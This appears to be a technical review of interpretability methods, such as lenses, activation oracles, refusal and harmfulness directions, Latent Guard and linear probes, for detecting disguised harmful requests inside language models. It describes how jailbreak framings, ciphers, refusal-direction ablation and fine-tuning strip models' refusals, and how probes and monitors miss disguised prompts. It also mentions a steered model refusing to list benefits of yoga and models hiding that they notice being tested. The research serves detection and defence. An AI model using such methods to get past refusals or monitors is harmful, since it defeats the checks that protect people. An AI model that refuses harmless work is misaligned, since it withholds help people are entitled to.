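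Fang and Marks tested the model on 50 two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. In its enciphered reasoning, the model identified the right person 73.5% of the time and the right state 83.7% of the time. They then checked how often the logit lens's top word at each layer was the English translation of the word the model was about to complete. The two matched most often in the intermediate to late layers, peaking around layer 58 of 80.

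Their explanation is that the model still represents the words in English at that depth. Earlier research found that the middle layers of multilingual models similarly represent many languages in terms of a dominant one. The match probably declines again because the last layers convert the English words into cipher letters.

Fang and Marks rebuilt the full reasoning without using the key to the cipher. They took the top word at layer 58 for each token, dropped repeated words, and had a small model, Llama-8B, turn the result into readable English. A larger model then graded this text against the true reasoning. Layer 40 scored much lower than layer 58. Averaging layers 54 to 62 helped little, but keeping only the words above a confidence threshold helped considerably. The paper describes the accuracy as "substantial" and plots the grades in a chart, but gives no figure. Some of the accuracy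 may come from the small model, which could fill gaps from its own knowledge. Given "Sally", "Ride" and "born", for instance, it might well add "California".

A cipher is easier to see through than domain substitution in one respect. "Pnxr" has no other meaning, so the English word is the only sensible thing for the model to represent. With domain substitution, even a perfectly accurate lens may return the ordinary meaning of "crane", because that meaning fits the rest of the message. Fang and Marks's training also made the lens more likely to work. They changed the model only lightly and taught it to encipher its own earlier reasoning, which they say may have preserved most of its original representations.

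### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens assumes that every layer stores information in the same coordinates. If an earlier layer held the two numbers from the cake example in reverse order, as (14, 2), the logit lens would give "crane" 69% and "cake" 26%, even though the information is the same. Swapping the numbers before the output step would restore the correct reading.

The Jacobian lens estimates a correction of this kind for each layer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define it as

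*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*)

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*(ℓ) · *h*)).

The derivative measures how a small change in the activation of token *t* at layer ℓ changes the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one, *t*′. Gurnee and colleagues average it over token positions and 1,000 ordinary texts. This separates what an activation generally tends to make the model output, now or later, from its effects in one particular context. If *J* leaves *h* unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

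In one example, the researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The lens returned "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. In another, the lens showed that the model had identified suspicious search results as a prompt injection. The second example is closer to what a detector needs, because the lens revealed an unstated judgement about a text the model was reading. These individual examples do not show how often the lens succeeds.

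The Jacobian lens gives noisy, largely uninterpretable readings in about the first third of the layers. In the last few layers, it mostly shows the next word the model will write, so a detector would use the layers in between. The basic version returns only single tokens, but *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) tests variants that return longer phrases.

Results also depend on which words the researcher looks for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applied the lens to a model built to study whether models notice, without saying so, that they are being tested. It used activations from just before the response to predict whether the model would emit a particular marker. With one readout, the median AUROC over four benchmarks was 0.531, barely better than guessing. A readout based on an extended word list reached 0.717, with individual benchmarks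 ranging from 0.516 to 0.821. Choosing such a list is harder for a disguised request, because nobody knows in advance which subject to include.

### Sorting the words by their role

DangerLens has a language model judge whatever words the lens returns, instead of relying on a fixed word list. Yang, Yan and colleagues (*DANGERLENS*, 2026) built it to compare models with different training histories. They trained some copies of Qwen1.5 directly on safe answers, and trained others on 1,000 harmful answers before giving them the same safety training. Both groups then refused almost every harmful request, and the researchers wanted to know whether they still differed internally.

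The method has four steps:

1. Apply the Jacobian lens to the model's answer at four points: its first token, and a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through.
2. Keep the 20 most probable words at each layer and point.
3. Give a judge model the request, its category of harm and one of the words, and have it rate how concretely the word expresses something harmful and relevant.
4. In a separate pass, have the judge assign the word a role.

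The main roles a word can have are a harmful goal, a means or enabler, recognition of the harm, and safety control, such as refusal or prevention. Two more roles cover benign analysis and words with no clear function. Yang and colleagues count the concrete goals and enablers in each list of 20 words. Counting recognition and safety control separately makes sense because a model that refuses a request would be expected to represent what is wrong with it.

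Across 800 openly harmful requests, models with the harmful history had higher counts at all three sizes tested. The largest average difference, in the model with 4 billion parameters, was 0.106 words per list, or about one extra word in every nine lists. The difference was close to zero in the first layer and grew with depth. In the same model it peaked at 0.255 near the middle, and in the models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters it peaked closer to the output. Replacing the Jacobian lens with the logit lens made the difference much smaller:

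| Model size | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.111 | −0.006 |
| 4 billion | 0.121 | 0.052 |
| 7 billion | 0.100 | 0.035 |

These figures come from one training run per size, so they differ slightly from the averages over three runs.

The judge is a problem when the method is used on disguised requests, because it sees the request along with the word and can supply a connection that the activations do not contain. In a case about cheating in an exam, it counted "secret" as an enabler, although the word is suspicious only next to the request. A human annotator agreed with the judge's relevance ratings on 107 of 110 explicit harmful terms, but explicit terms are the easy cases, and the annotator did not check the roles it assigned.

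If the judge missed the disguise in a request, it might dismiss the word that revealed the target domain as irrelevant. If it saw through the disguise, it might interpret neutral words as harmful, and the result would reflect the judge's understanding of the text instead of the model's. Showing the judge only the words, without the request, would avoid both problems but give it less information. DangerLens also compares two versions of a model on the same harmful requests, so its results don't include a false-positive rate for harmless ones.

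### Describing activations in sentences

A sentence can express a subject that no single token captures. One way to read such a subject is to train a language model, called an oracle, to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the oracle's prompt contains an ordinary question and placeholder tokens, where the researchers insert the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) explains that the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it examines. For the party messages, one could insert the activations from "crane" and ask what object the writer has in mind.

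The oracle nearly always gives an answer, and the answer doesn't indicate how certain the oracle is. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites an earlier warning that an oracle often answers even when its confidence is low. An oracle can also have blind spots for particular concepts after further fine-tuning, so its failure to mention a concept, like a probe's failure to detect one, is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

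Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced, do without them. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a description *z*. A second, the reconstructor, turns *z* back into an activation. Training reduces the squared error

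‖*h* − reconstruction(*z*)‖²

so a description scores well if it preserves enough information to rebuild *h*. Nothing in this formula forces the description to be readable. The researchers therefore start both models on text summaries and penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far from ordinary language. The trained pairs recover 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

In a harmless test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit", which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. To check, the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description and reconstructed activations from both versions. Adding the difference between them to the model's activation changed the rhyme about half the time, so the description had roughly identified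 something that influenced the output.

Descriptions also include invented details. For a text about a historical dynasty, they might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found general themes more reliable than specific details, and claims that recur over several tokens more reliable than isolated ones. Because a hidden subject is a theme, these findings are fairly encouraging for detecting one, but the theme that recurs most often in a disguised request may well be the surface domain.

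It is harder to tell which model made the inference. If a description of the building-site messages mentions a party, the original model may have recognised the disguise, or the verbaliser may have inferred the party from activations that encode only cranes and deadlines. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested a related worry by giving the verbaliser the original text instead of the activations, and found that on some tasks the activations added nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly expect that a language model with the full text would do well on all their accuracy tests. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) includes a check that asks the original model for the hidden attribute, such as an essay writer's native language, in 32 different wordings. If a description identifies the attribute when all 32 questions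 fail, it is more likely to have revealed something new.

Where no such answer is available, researchers can change the input and check whether the descriptions change accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to study a model's unspoken suspicion that it was being tested. Descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in real use, and less often after the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. The same method would suit disguised subjects. If the descriptions are trustworthy, they should mention the party less often as the clues to it become weaker.

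### Metaphors and disguised requests

Metaphors are a harmless way to test whether a lens can reveal a target domain, the subject a metaphor is used to describe. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares logit-lens readings for a word in a literal and a metaphorical sentence. At layer 24, the readings were words for physical properties when the use was literal, and words for emotion ("cold" and "heavy"), social tone ("sharp") or intelligence ("bright") when it was metaphorical.

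This is almost what a detector of domain substitution would have to do. Adding a word's direction to other contexts also imposed that word's own target on them, so the paper argues against a single direction for figurative language. But Li and colleagues found a subspace shared by many kinds of metaphor. Both may be right, since a model could mark a phrase as figurative in one part of its activations and represent the intended subject in another. However, *Contrastive Projection* uses familiar metaphors, not improvised ones, and its method needs a literal sentence for comparison, which a detector would have to find first.

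Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing a disguised harmful request in *Predictive Concept Decoders*. Their encoder reduces each of a model's activations to 16 active concepts out of 32,768. A decoder receives those concepts and a question, but not the original text. The encoder and decoder first learn together by predicting how ordinary web texts continue. The decoder then learns to answer questions about the model's assumptions about its user.

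The researchers combined 50 harmful actions with three known ways of framing a request to get Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply. They gave the decoder only activations from the prompt and asked what the assistant was thinking about. An answer counted as a success if it identified the harmful action. On one framing, the decoder succeeded 50% of the time, while every other method, including asking Llama itself with a transcript, stayed below 30%. On the most complicated framing, the limit of 16 concepts lost too much information, and removing it more than tripled the decoder's success rate.

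The activations thus revealed more than the model could report about itself. The comparison included only Llama, so we don't know whether a stronger model reading the prompt would have done better still, as the second model did in the Taboo experiment. All the scores are also somewhat optimistic, because each is the best of three question wordings for that method and framing. These disguises change the framing of a request, not the vocabulary of its subject, so where words for the harmful action remain in the prompt, the decoder may simply pick up those words. Domain substitution removes them. The earlier finding that an innocuous word's representation can move towards a harmful meaning suggests that there may still be something to read, but we don't know how reliably a decoder could name it.

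A more modest approach is to choose from a list of possible explanations. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, did this for instructions that an attacker plants in the results an AI agent receives from its tools. They trained probes that detected such instructions with an AUROC of at least 0.93 in eight models. To find out what the probes were measuring, they compared the probe scores with the model's preference between paired statements, such as one saying that a tool result appears to contain malicious instructions and one saying that it doesn't. The best explanation differed from model to model. The same method could compare a disguised request with a list of candidate subjects, but it would miss any subject not on the list.

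All these methods also depend on the layer where the hidden subject is readable, and the evidence on that conflicts. Rahman (2026), in *Truth Lies Deep*, examined harmful requests wrapped in innocent stories in three families of small models. Harm was detectable in early layers, but the signal collapsed after about 15% to 20% of the depth, and detection from late layers fell below 20%. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that, for a broad sample of harmful prompts, the signal grew steadily from layer 8 to layer 32.

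If Rahman's result holds for domain substitution, the vocabulary lenses would have difficulty detecting the harm, because their early readings are noisy. But the result may not hold, because early layers mostly encode the words themselves, and the early sign of harm could come from harmful words that remain in the story. A request written entirely in the vocabulary of another domain would have no such words, and any sign of its target could appear only after the model had begun to represent the text's meaning.

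## Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

A detector needs only a score for harmfulness and doesn't have to identify the hidden subject. A single direction in the model's internal representations can supply that score if it tracks harmfulness. In 2024 researchers found a direction that controlled whether a model refused, which made it look like a strong candidate.

### A direction that controls refusal

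Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded activations at the template tokens, the fixed markers between the user's instruction and the reply. For each layer and template token, they subtracted the mean harmless activation from the mean harmful one to get a candidate direction. They then used another 32 instructions of each kind to pick the candidate with the strongest effect on refusal and little effect on anything else.

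They tested the chosen difference *r* in two ways. With *r̂* for the same vector scaled to length 1, the two interventions are

addition: *h*′ = *h* + *r*

ablation: *h*′ = *h* − (*r̂*·*h*) *r̂*

Ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along the direction *r̂*. If *r̂* is (1, 0), ablation turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). Arditi and colleagues added the direction at one layer and ablated it at all layers, at every token in both cases.

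Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Ablation made them refuse far less often and produce unsafe answers. Addition made them refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous and strain the body. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and used a separate classifier to judge whether it was unsafe.

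This direction is the mean for harmful requests minus the mean for harmless ones. Chat models refuse most openly harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so the difference reflects refusal as well as harmfulness. The selection step then favours refusal. Many people understandably took the direction for a measure of harm, given how it is computed, and Gemma's excuse reads as if the model had come to regard yoga as a hazard. But the excuse is weak evidence, since a model that has started a refusal will probably go on to give some reason for it.

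*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) also weakened the claim that there is only one refusal direction, by identifying several that influence refusal independently of one another. A model can also compute a refusal without expressing it. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) cut Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 97% to 2% by steering it towards a compliant persona, then restored the rate by removing the persona direction at a late layer.

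### Two token positions and four groups of prompts

To separate harmfulness from refusal, researchers need cases where a model makes a mistake, either answering a harmful instruction or refusing a harmless one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected such cases in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, along with harmful instructions the model refused and harmless ones it accepted. None of the instructions in these four groups used a special technique to get around a refusal.

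The researchers had noticed that models refused harmful instructions much less often when the template tokens after the instruction were missing. This was puzzling because the last token of the instruction can already draw on the whole request. Perhaps the model represents the harm at that token but forms its refusal only at the template tokens. So they compared activations at the last token of the instruction and the last token of the prompt, just before the reply.

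At each position, the two ordinary groups defined two clusters. The mistakes then showed what the position encodes:

| Group | Nearer cluster at the end of the instruction | Nearer cluster just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted harmful | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| Refused harmless | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

At the last token of the instruction, activations grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, regardless of whether the model refused it. Just before the reply, they grouped by whether the model refused. The researchers also checked the other template tokens and a few tokens before them. Only at the last token of the instruction did harmful instructions the model accepted group with other harmful ones, and harmless instructions it refused group with other harmless ones, in every model tested. A detector that reads activations one or two tokens away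 could therefore be measuring something other than harmfulness.

The blog version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises an objection to its own evidence. Activations just before the reply might also group by harmfulness, but as the model mistakenly represents it. A model that accepts a harmful instruction may have come to represent it as harmless by then. The clusters would look the same either way, so the researchers turned to steering.

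### The reply inversion test

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction, as the difference between the harmful and harmless cluster centres, and a refusal direction just before the reply. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1, but adding either one made models refuse harmless instructions. A model can be expected to refuse a request for a cake recipe whether it takes the recipe to be dangerous or has simply been pushed into refusing, so an ordinary request cannot distinguish the two directions.

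The reply inversion test changes the request into a question about the request. The prompt states that a user wants to make a cake, asks whether this could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A judgement of harm now leads to an agreeable word, and the refusing word means that the request is fine. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the result with one harmless and one openly harmful request:

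| Request in the question | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | "No" | added: "Certainly" | added: "No" |
| Something openly harmful | "Certainly" | subtracted: "No" | added: "No" |

In the cake row, the harmfulness direction changes the model's verdict and the refusal direction does not. The refusal result is not very informative on its own, because a vector with no effect at all would give the same result. The harmful row is better evidence, because there the refusal direction changes a correct "Certainly" to "No", which taken literally means that the request is harmless. A direction that encoded harmfulness would have pushed the answer towards "Certainly". The harmfulness direction can't just be promoting certain words, since it produces refusals in one format and "Certainly" in the other.

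When the researchers presented the test online, a reader questioned whether "No" is really a refusal, since a model that refused would decline to answer the question, and "No" is an answer. If adding the refusal direction mostly produces "No", the reader argued, the direction may not control refusal. The researchers replied that they named it the refusal direction because it makes the model produce words that convey refusal, and that the exact words depend on the context. They considered it an open question whether models represent declining to answer as such, or whether refusal in a language model amounts to producing those words. The reader then asked what would happen without the instruction to choose between "Certainly" and "No". The researchers expected that the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes still answer with something like "No".

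This concession supports the argument about detectors. If the refusal direction is tied to certain words at the start of a reply, it is a poor measure of what a model has understood about a request. But the test then contrasts harmfulness with something shallower than a decision to refuse.

### Replication in other models

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, repeated the comparison of positions in 15 models with a different test. The test relies on models disagreeing about what to refuse, which happens even when they have the same training data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how often small models failed to refuse each of about 3,200 disguised or otherwise adversarial prompts. Two copies of one pretrained model, given the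 same safety training in a different order, agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98). Two models pretrained separately on the same data agreed less well (0.81). Whether a model refuses a given prompt therefore depends partly on chance in its training.

Mishra and colleagues take two models, A and B, and keep only the prompts that one refuses and the other answers. On these prompts, let π(A) be the chance that a prompt A refused gets a higher score from A's activations than a prompt A answered, and define π(B) in the same way for B. Then

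Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1.

If the scores depend only on the prompt, both models rank the prompts identically. Because B answered every prompt that A refused, a ranking that fits A's refusals well must fit B's poorly to the same extent, as in 0.7 + 0.3 − 1 = 0. If each score follows its own model's decision, both values can be high, as in 0.7 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.4.

Scores from the end of the instruction were largely shared between models, and scores from just before the reply followed each model's own decision, as Zhao and colleagues' account predicts. Mishra and colleagues note a gap in the test, since a refusal tendency shared by all the models would also give a Π of zero.

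The separation also depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu et al., 2026) found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five model families. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and became less similar between layers 20 and 28. In the middle of the network, a high score along one direction usually comes with a high score along the other, so choosing the right token is not enough to isolate harmfulness.

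### How Latent Guard works

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness signal into a detector called Latent Guard. It compares a new prompt with the average harmful and the average harmless prompt, at the last token of the instruction:

score(*x*) = average over all layers of [cos(*h*, mean harmful) − cos(*h*, mean harmless)]

Latent Guard flags the prompt if the score is zero or more. Mishra and colleagues, who rebuilt it exactly, describe the training data as 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered. Harm and refusal therefore coincide in the training examples, as they did for Arditi and colleagues' direction, and Latent Guard relies entirely on the token position to distinguish them. Some of the harmless examples come from XSTest, so the averages already include some requests that sound alarming but are harmless.

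In a two-layer example, a prompt's activation is (3, 4) at both layers. At the first layer, the harmless mean is (0, 5) and the harmful mean is (5, 0). The activation's cosine similarity is 0.8 with the harmless mean and 0.6 with the harmful mean, so this layer contributes 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. At the second layer, the harmless mean is the same but the harmful mean is (4, 3). The cosine with the harmful mean is 0.96, so this layer contributes 0.96 − 0.8 = +0.16. The average is −0.02, so Latent Guard lets the prompt through even though its activation at the second layer is closer to the harmful mean.

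A disguised request could easily produce this pattern. In the early layers, the model's representation of the request mostly reflects its innocent words, and the average gives these layers as much weight as the layers that represent its intended meaning. The average also includes the embedding layer, which comes before any processing and holds only the identity of the last token. Mishra and colleagues also tried a version that skips the first quarter of the layers.

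In the original evaluation, Zhao and colleagues tested Latent Guard on harmful prompts that had got past the models' refusals through appended strings of text, persuasive wording or ready-made templates. Latent Guard was competitive overall with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate classifier that Meta trained to detect harmful content, and did especially well on the persuasion prompts. With Qwen2 as the host model, it classified 75% of them correctly, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. It also did well on harmless prompts that the models had wrongly refused.

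Latent Guard's 75% on the persuasion prompts is impressive for a method that needs only a few averages. But all the prompts in that test were harmful, so the score is only the share it caught, and a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The comparison would be more informative if both detectors were set to the same false-positive rate. Latent Guard also did considerably worse in later tests by Mishra and colleagues on reworded prompts.

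Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions they had previously refused. The harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction hardly changed, so the fine-tuning apparently broke the link between that signal and refusal. A company that hosts models fine-tuned by its customers could therefore keep using a detector built before the fine-tuning. This would be less useful against someone who runs the model privately and can switch the detector off.

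### Is there one harmfulness direction?

Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies from one category of risk to another. A detector that uses a single direction averaged over many categories may therefore give low scores to harmful requests from categories that were rare in the training data. The refusal direction was more consistent across categories, which makes sense if a model declines fraud and violence in much the same words.

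Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They trained a separate probe for each of 55 categories of harm, such as employment scams and data theft, in Llama 3.1 8B. They then measured how many dimensions the 55 directions span using effective rank, the smallest number of perpendicular directions that accounts for a chosen share of the vectors' total squared length. For a 95% share, the effective rank was 1 in every layer except the second to last. If the 55 vectors were equally long and equally similar to one another, this would require a cosine of about 0.95 between any two, so the probes were nearly identical.

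The design may have produced much of that similarity. Every probe had to separate ten harmful prompts from ten prompts out of the same general collection of instructions. Its direction therefore has two parts, roughly speaking:

direction for category *k* ≈ (mean of *k* − mean of all harmful prompts) + (mean of all harmful prompts − mean of safe prompts)

Only the first part is specific to the category. The second part is common to all 55 probes and includes any difference in style between the two collections as well as any general sense of harm. If the second part is much longer than the first, the probes will be nearly parallel even if the model represents each kind of harm differently.

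Other results in the paper suggest that the shared direction isn't a clean measure of harm. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data, but that data was only a tenth of the tokens from ten prompts on each side, or about two prompts' worth. When tested on new material, with harmful requests from another benchmark and school mathematics problems as the safe set, the combined probes averaged 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. The words that the probes scored highest included "say", "top" and "stopped".

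Shah and colleagues then removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a second probe on what was left. The second probes were also highly accurate. Removing the main direction hardly changed the model's behaviour, with the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts going from 89% to 91%. If the model relied on this direction alone to recognise harm, it would probably refuse less often without it. Steering with the direction cut the success rate of one automated attack from 94% to 50%, but a vector can push a model towards refusal even if the model does not normally use it.

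### A direction that depends on how it is extracted

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) used larger groups and stricter tests. It studied 12 models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, consisting of a base model, a chat model and an "abliterated" model from each of four families. An abliterated model is a chat model with its refusal direction permanently removed from the weights using Arditi and colleagues' method.

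For each model, Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts and tested it partly on collections not used in the fitting. The average AUROC was 0.982, and the direction caught 80% of the harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. A plain difference of means had nearly the same AUROC, 0.975, but caught only 71% at the same false-positive rate. The direction also separated harmful prompts from XSTest's alarming but harmless ones, with an average AUROC of at least 0.975.

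Detection in the abliterated models was within 0.003 AUROC of that in the ordinary chat models. This supports Zhao and colleagues, because the harm signal remained after the refusal mechanism was removed. Base models gave similar results, so models seem to acquire most of what the direction measures from ordinary text, before refusal training.

The direction varied more with the extraction method than its performance did. Llorente-Saguer extracted activations from the same layer in several ways. One method uses the last template token, as Arditi and colleagues did. Another is max-pooling, which takes the largest value in each dimension across all tokens of the prompt. For example, two tokens with activations (3, 0) and (1, 5) become (3, 5), a combination that may not occur at any token. In the four chat models, the directions from these two methods were 73° apart on average (a cosine of about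 0.29). Each direction still separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.9, even on activations extracted with the other method.

One explanation is that max-pooling captures harmfulness and the last template token captures refusal. Another is that two such different ways of summarizing a prompt would give different directions for almost any property. Llorente-Saguer's measurements don't rule out either explanation. They do show that the small cosine between Zhao and colleagues' two directions is weak evidence by itself, because those directions also come from different tokens. The case for two separate concepts depends mainly on the reply inversion test and on harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

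Llorente-Saguer also removed each direction and fitted a new one. The average AUROC in the chat models fell to 0.598 with max-pooling and to 0.780 at the last template token. Shah and colleagues' second probes still worked, but they had removed a probe's direction, whereas Llorente-Saguer removed the difference between the harmful and harmless means. Suppose the means differ by (4, 2) and a probe has learned the direction (1, 0). Removing the probe's direction leaves a difference of (0, 2), which a second probe can use. Removing the difference of means makes the two means coincide, which leaves little for fitting a new direction. Accurate second probes are therefore poor evidence that a model has many separate representations of harm.

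All the harmful prompts in AdvBench, a widely used collection, end in a full stop, whereas almost none do in the collection of harmless instructions that researchers usually compare it with. A classifier that used only the final punctuation reached an AUROC above 0.99. Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before fitting anything. This matters a great deal for a direction read at the last token of the instruction, because that token may be the full stop. Punctuation could in principle even produce the clustering that Zhao and colleagues found, since prompts from one collection end the same way whether or not the model accepts them. But it is a much less plausible explanation for a model answering that baking a cake might cause harm.

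### What a probe can add to refusal

A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply with it, and those are the requests for which a probe is worth having. Mishra and colleagues express the benefit as a sum. Set the probe's threshold so that it flags as many harmless prompts as the model refuses. Then

gain = (share of harmful requests answered × share of those that the probe catches) − (share refused × share of those that the probe misses).

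Whether a probe detects more harmful requests than refusal does depends on whether the model represents harm in the requests it answers. Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful requests, and a probe catches 90% of those and half of the rest. The probe then detects 14 percentage points more of the harmful requests than refusal does (0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14). If it catches only a tenth of the harmful requests that the model answers, the gain is −0.02, and refusal alone is the better detector.

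The harmfulness signal evidently survives some disguises. Zhao and colleagues found that prompts designed to get around refusals all lowered the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of these prompts and fell for others. Chua and colleagues compared three known attack methods in late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. One suppressed refusal and left harmfulness intact, a second suppressed harmfulness, and a third suppressed both, so the representations of its prompts lay close to those of harmless ones. A harmfulness probe at the end of the instruction would be much help only against the first method.

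Domain substitution could belong with any of the three. Unlike domain substitution, the appended strings and templates that Zhao and colleagues tested usually leave the words of the original harmful request in the prompt. Llorente-Saguer tested no disguised prompts. Latent Guard could catch a request written in another domain's vocabulary only if the model represented the target domain by the last token of the instruction.

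The harmfulness signal may still appear during the model's reply. Chua and colleagues averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of the reply and found that the signal returned strongly for two of the three attacks and moderately for the third. The models seemed to represent content as harmful while writing it, even when they had not represented the request that way. A detector could keep reading activations after the reply begins, but it would then have to stop an answer already under way. This may help less with domain substitution, because the model's answer can also stay in the surface domain.

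## Whether probes learn harmfulness or vocabulary

Most of the directions described so far came from harmful and harmless prompts that also differ in vocabulary. A probe trained on such prompts may detect alarming words instead of harmfulness, in which case it would miss disguised requests, which lack those words.

A text-only baseline helps show whether a probe measures harmfulness or vocabulary. Researchers train a classifier on word counts alone from the same prompts, then compare it with the probe on the same test set. If the word-count classifier does as well, the probe's score is no evidence that its direction measures anything beyond vocabulary. A model computes its activations from the prompt, so they contain no information about the request that the text lacks, and a strong enough text classifier could match any probe. When a probe beats the word-count classifier, the model has already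 done some of the interpretation and represented the result in a form that a simple classifier can use.

### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

Wang, Wei and colleagues argue in *False Sense of Security* (2025; final version in Findings of ACL, July 2026) that probes mostly learn surface patterns. They trained classifiers on the last token's activation in the last layer of seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate when the training and test prompts came from the same collections.

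They then trained on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, together with one of two collections of harmful questions, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The test prompts came from collections the probes had never seen. The paper puts the loss of accuracy at 15 to 99 percentage points, but the loss depends heavily on the type of prompt:

| Unseen collection | Type of prompt | Accuracy | Loss in points |
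|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | harmless | 79% to 95% | 4 to 21 |
| AdvBench | harmful | 0.4% to 43% | 56 to 99 |
| HarmBench | harmful | 0% to 31% | 69 to 99 |

The probes mostly failed by missing harmful prompts. A threshold that doesn't suit the new data could explain some of this, but not all, because in six of the seven models the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. In the larger Gemma model, it flagged 10% of the harmless prompts and none of the harmful ones. Grammar may be part of the explanation. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions, so a probe could have learned to associate questions with harm.

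More varied training data reduces the loss. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and benign text, with about 105,000 prompts. With ordinary cross-validation, which mixes every dataset into both training and test data, a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin left one dataset at a time out of training and tested on it, the AUROC was 0.912. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8 to 16.5 points.

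Ordinary cross-validation gives inflated scores partly because six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely benign, so a probe can label prompts from these datasets correctly just by identifying which dataset they came from. The dataset is easy to identify from a prompt's activations. A classifier that Fomin trained to do this was right 89% of the time, and one that used sparse autoencoder features was right 96.6% of the time.

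To find the features that serve as shortcuts, Fomin compared each feature's weight *w* in the full classifier with its weight after leaving out dataset *i*:

retention = smallest value, over all datasets *i*, of *w*(without *i*) / *w*

A feature whose weight falls from 2 to 0.2 when one dataset is missing has a retention of at most 0.1, so its usefulness depends on that dataset. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features were shortcuts by this measure. Standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight in training, did not close the gap.

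Llorente-Saguer's direction, fitted only to AdvBench and Alpaca prompts, also worked on HarmBench and two other unseen collections. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' result, but the experiments differ in two ways. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist largely of direct instructions, so the direction was not tested on a change from questions to instructions. Llorente-Saguer also used AUROC, which measures only how well prompts are ranked, whereas Wang and colleagues used accuracy, which also depends on whether the threshold set on the training data suits the new data.

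### Changing one part of the prompt at a time

A failure on new data does not show what a probe has learned, so Wang and colleagues ran four further tests.

They first replaced the probe with naive Bayes, a classifier based on word counts. It multiplies how much more common each word is in harmful training prompts than in harmless ones. If one word is 20 times as common in harmful prompts and another is five times as common in harmless ones, a prompt with both gets odds of 4 to 1 in favour of harm. Using single words and word pairs, this method was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, usually above 95%. High accuracy on these collections therefore does not require an understanding of harm. The probes may still not use the same words, since two classifiers can agree for different reasons. The 2025 version makes this comparison only on familiar data, but *Linear Probes Transfer from Base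 to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* cites the 2026 version as finding that word-count classifiers failed on new data too.

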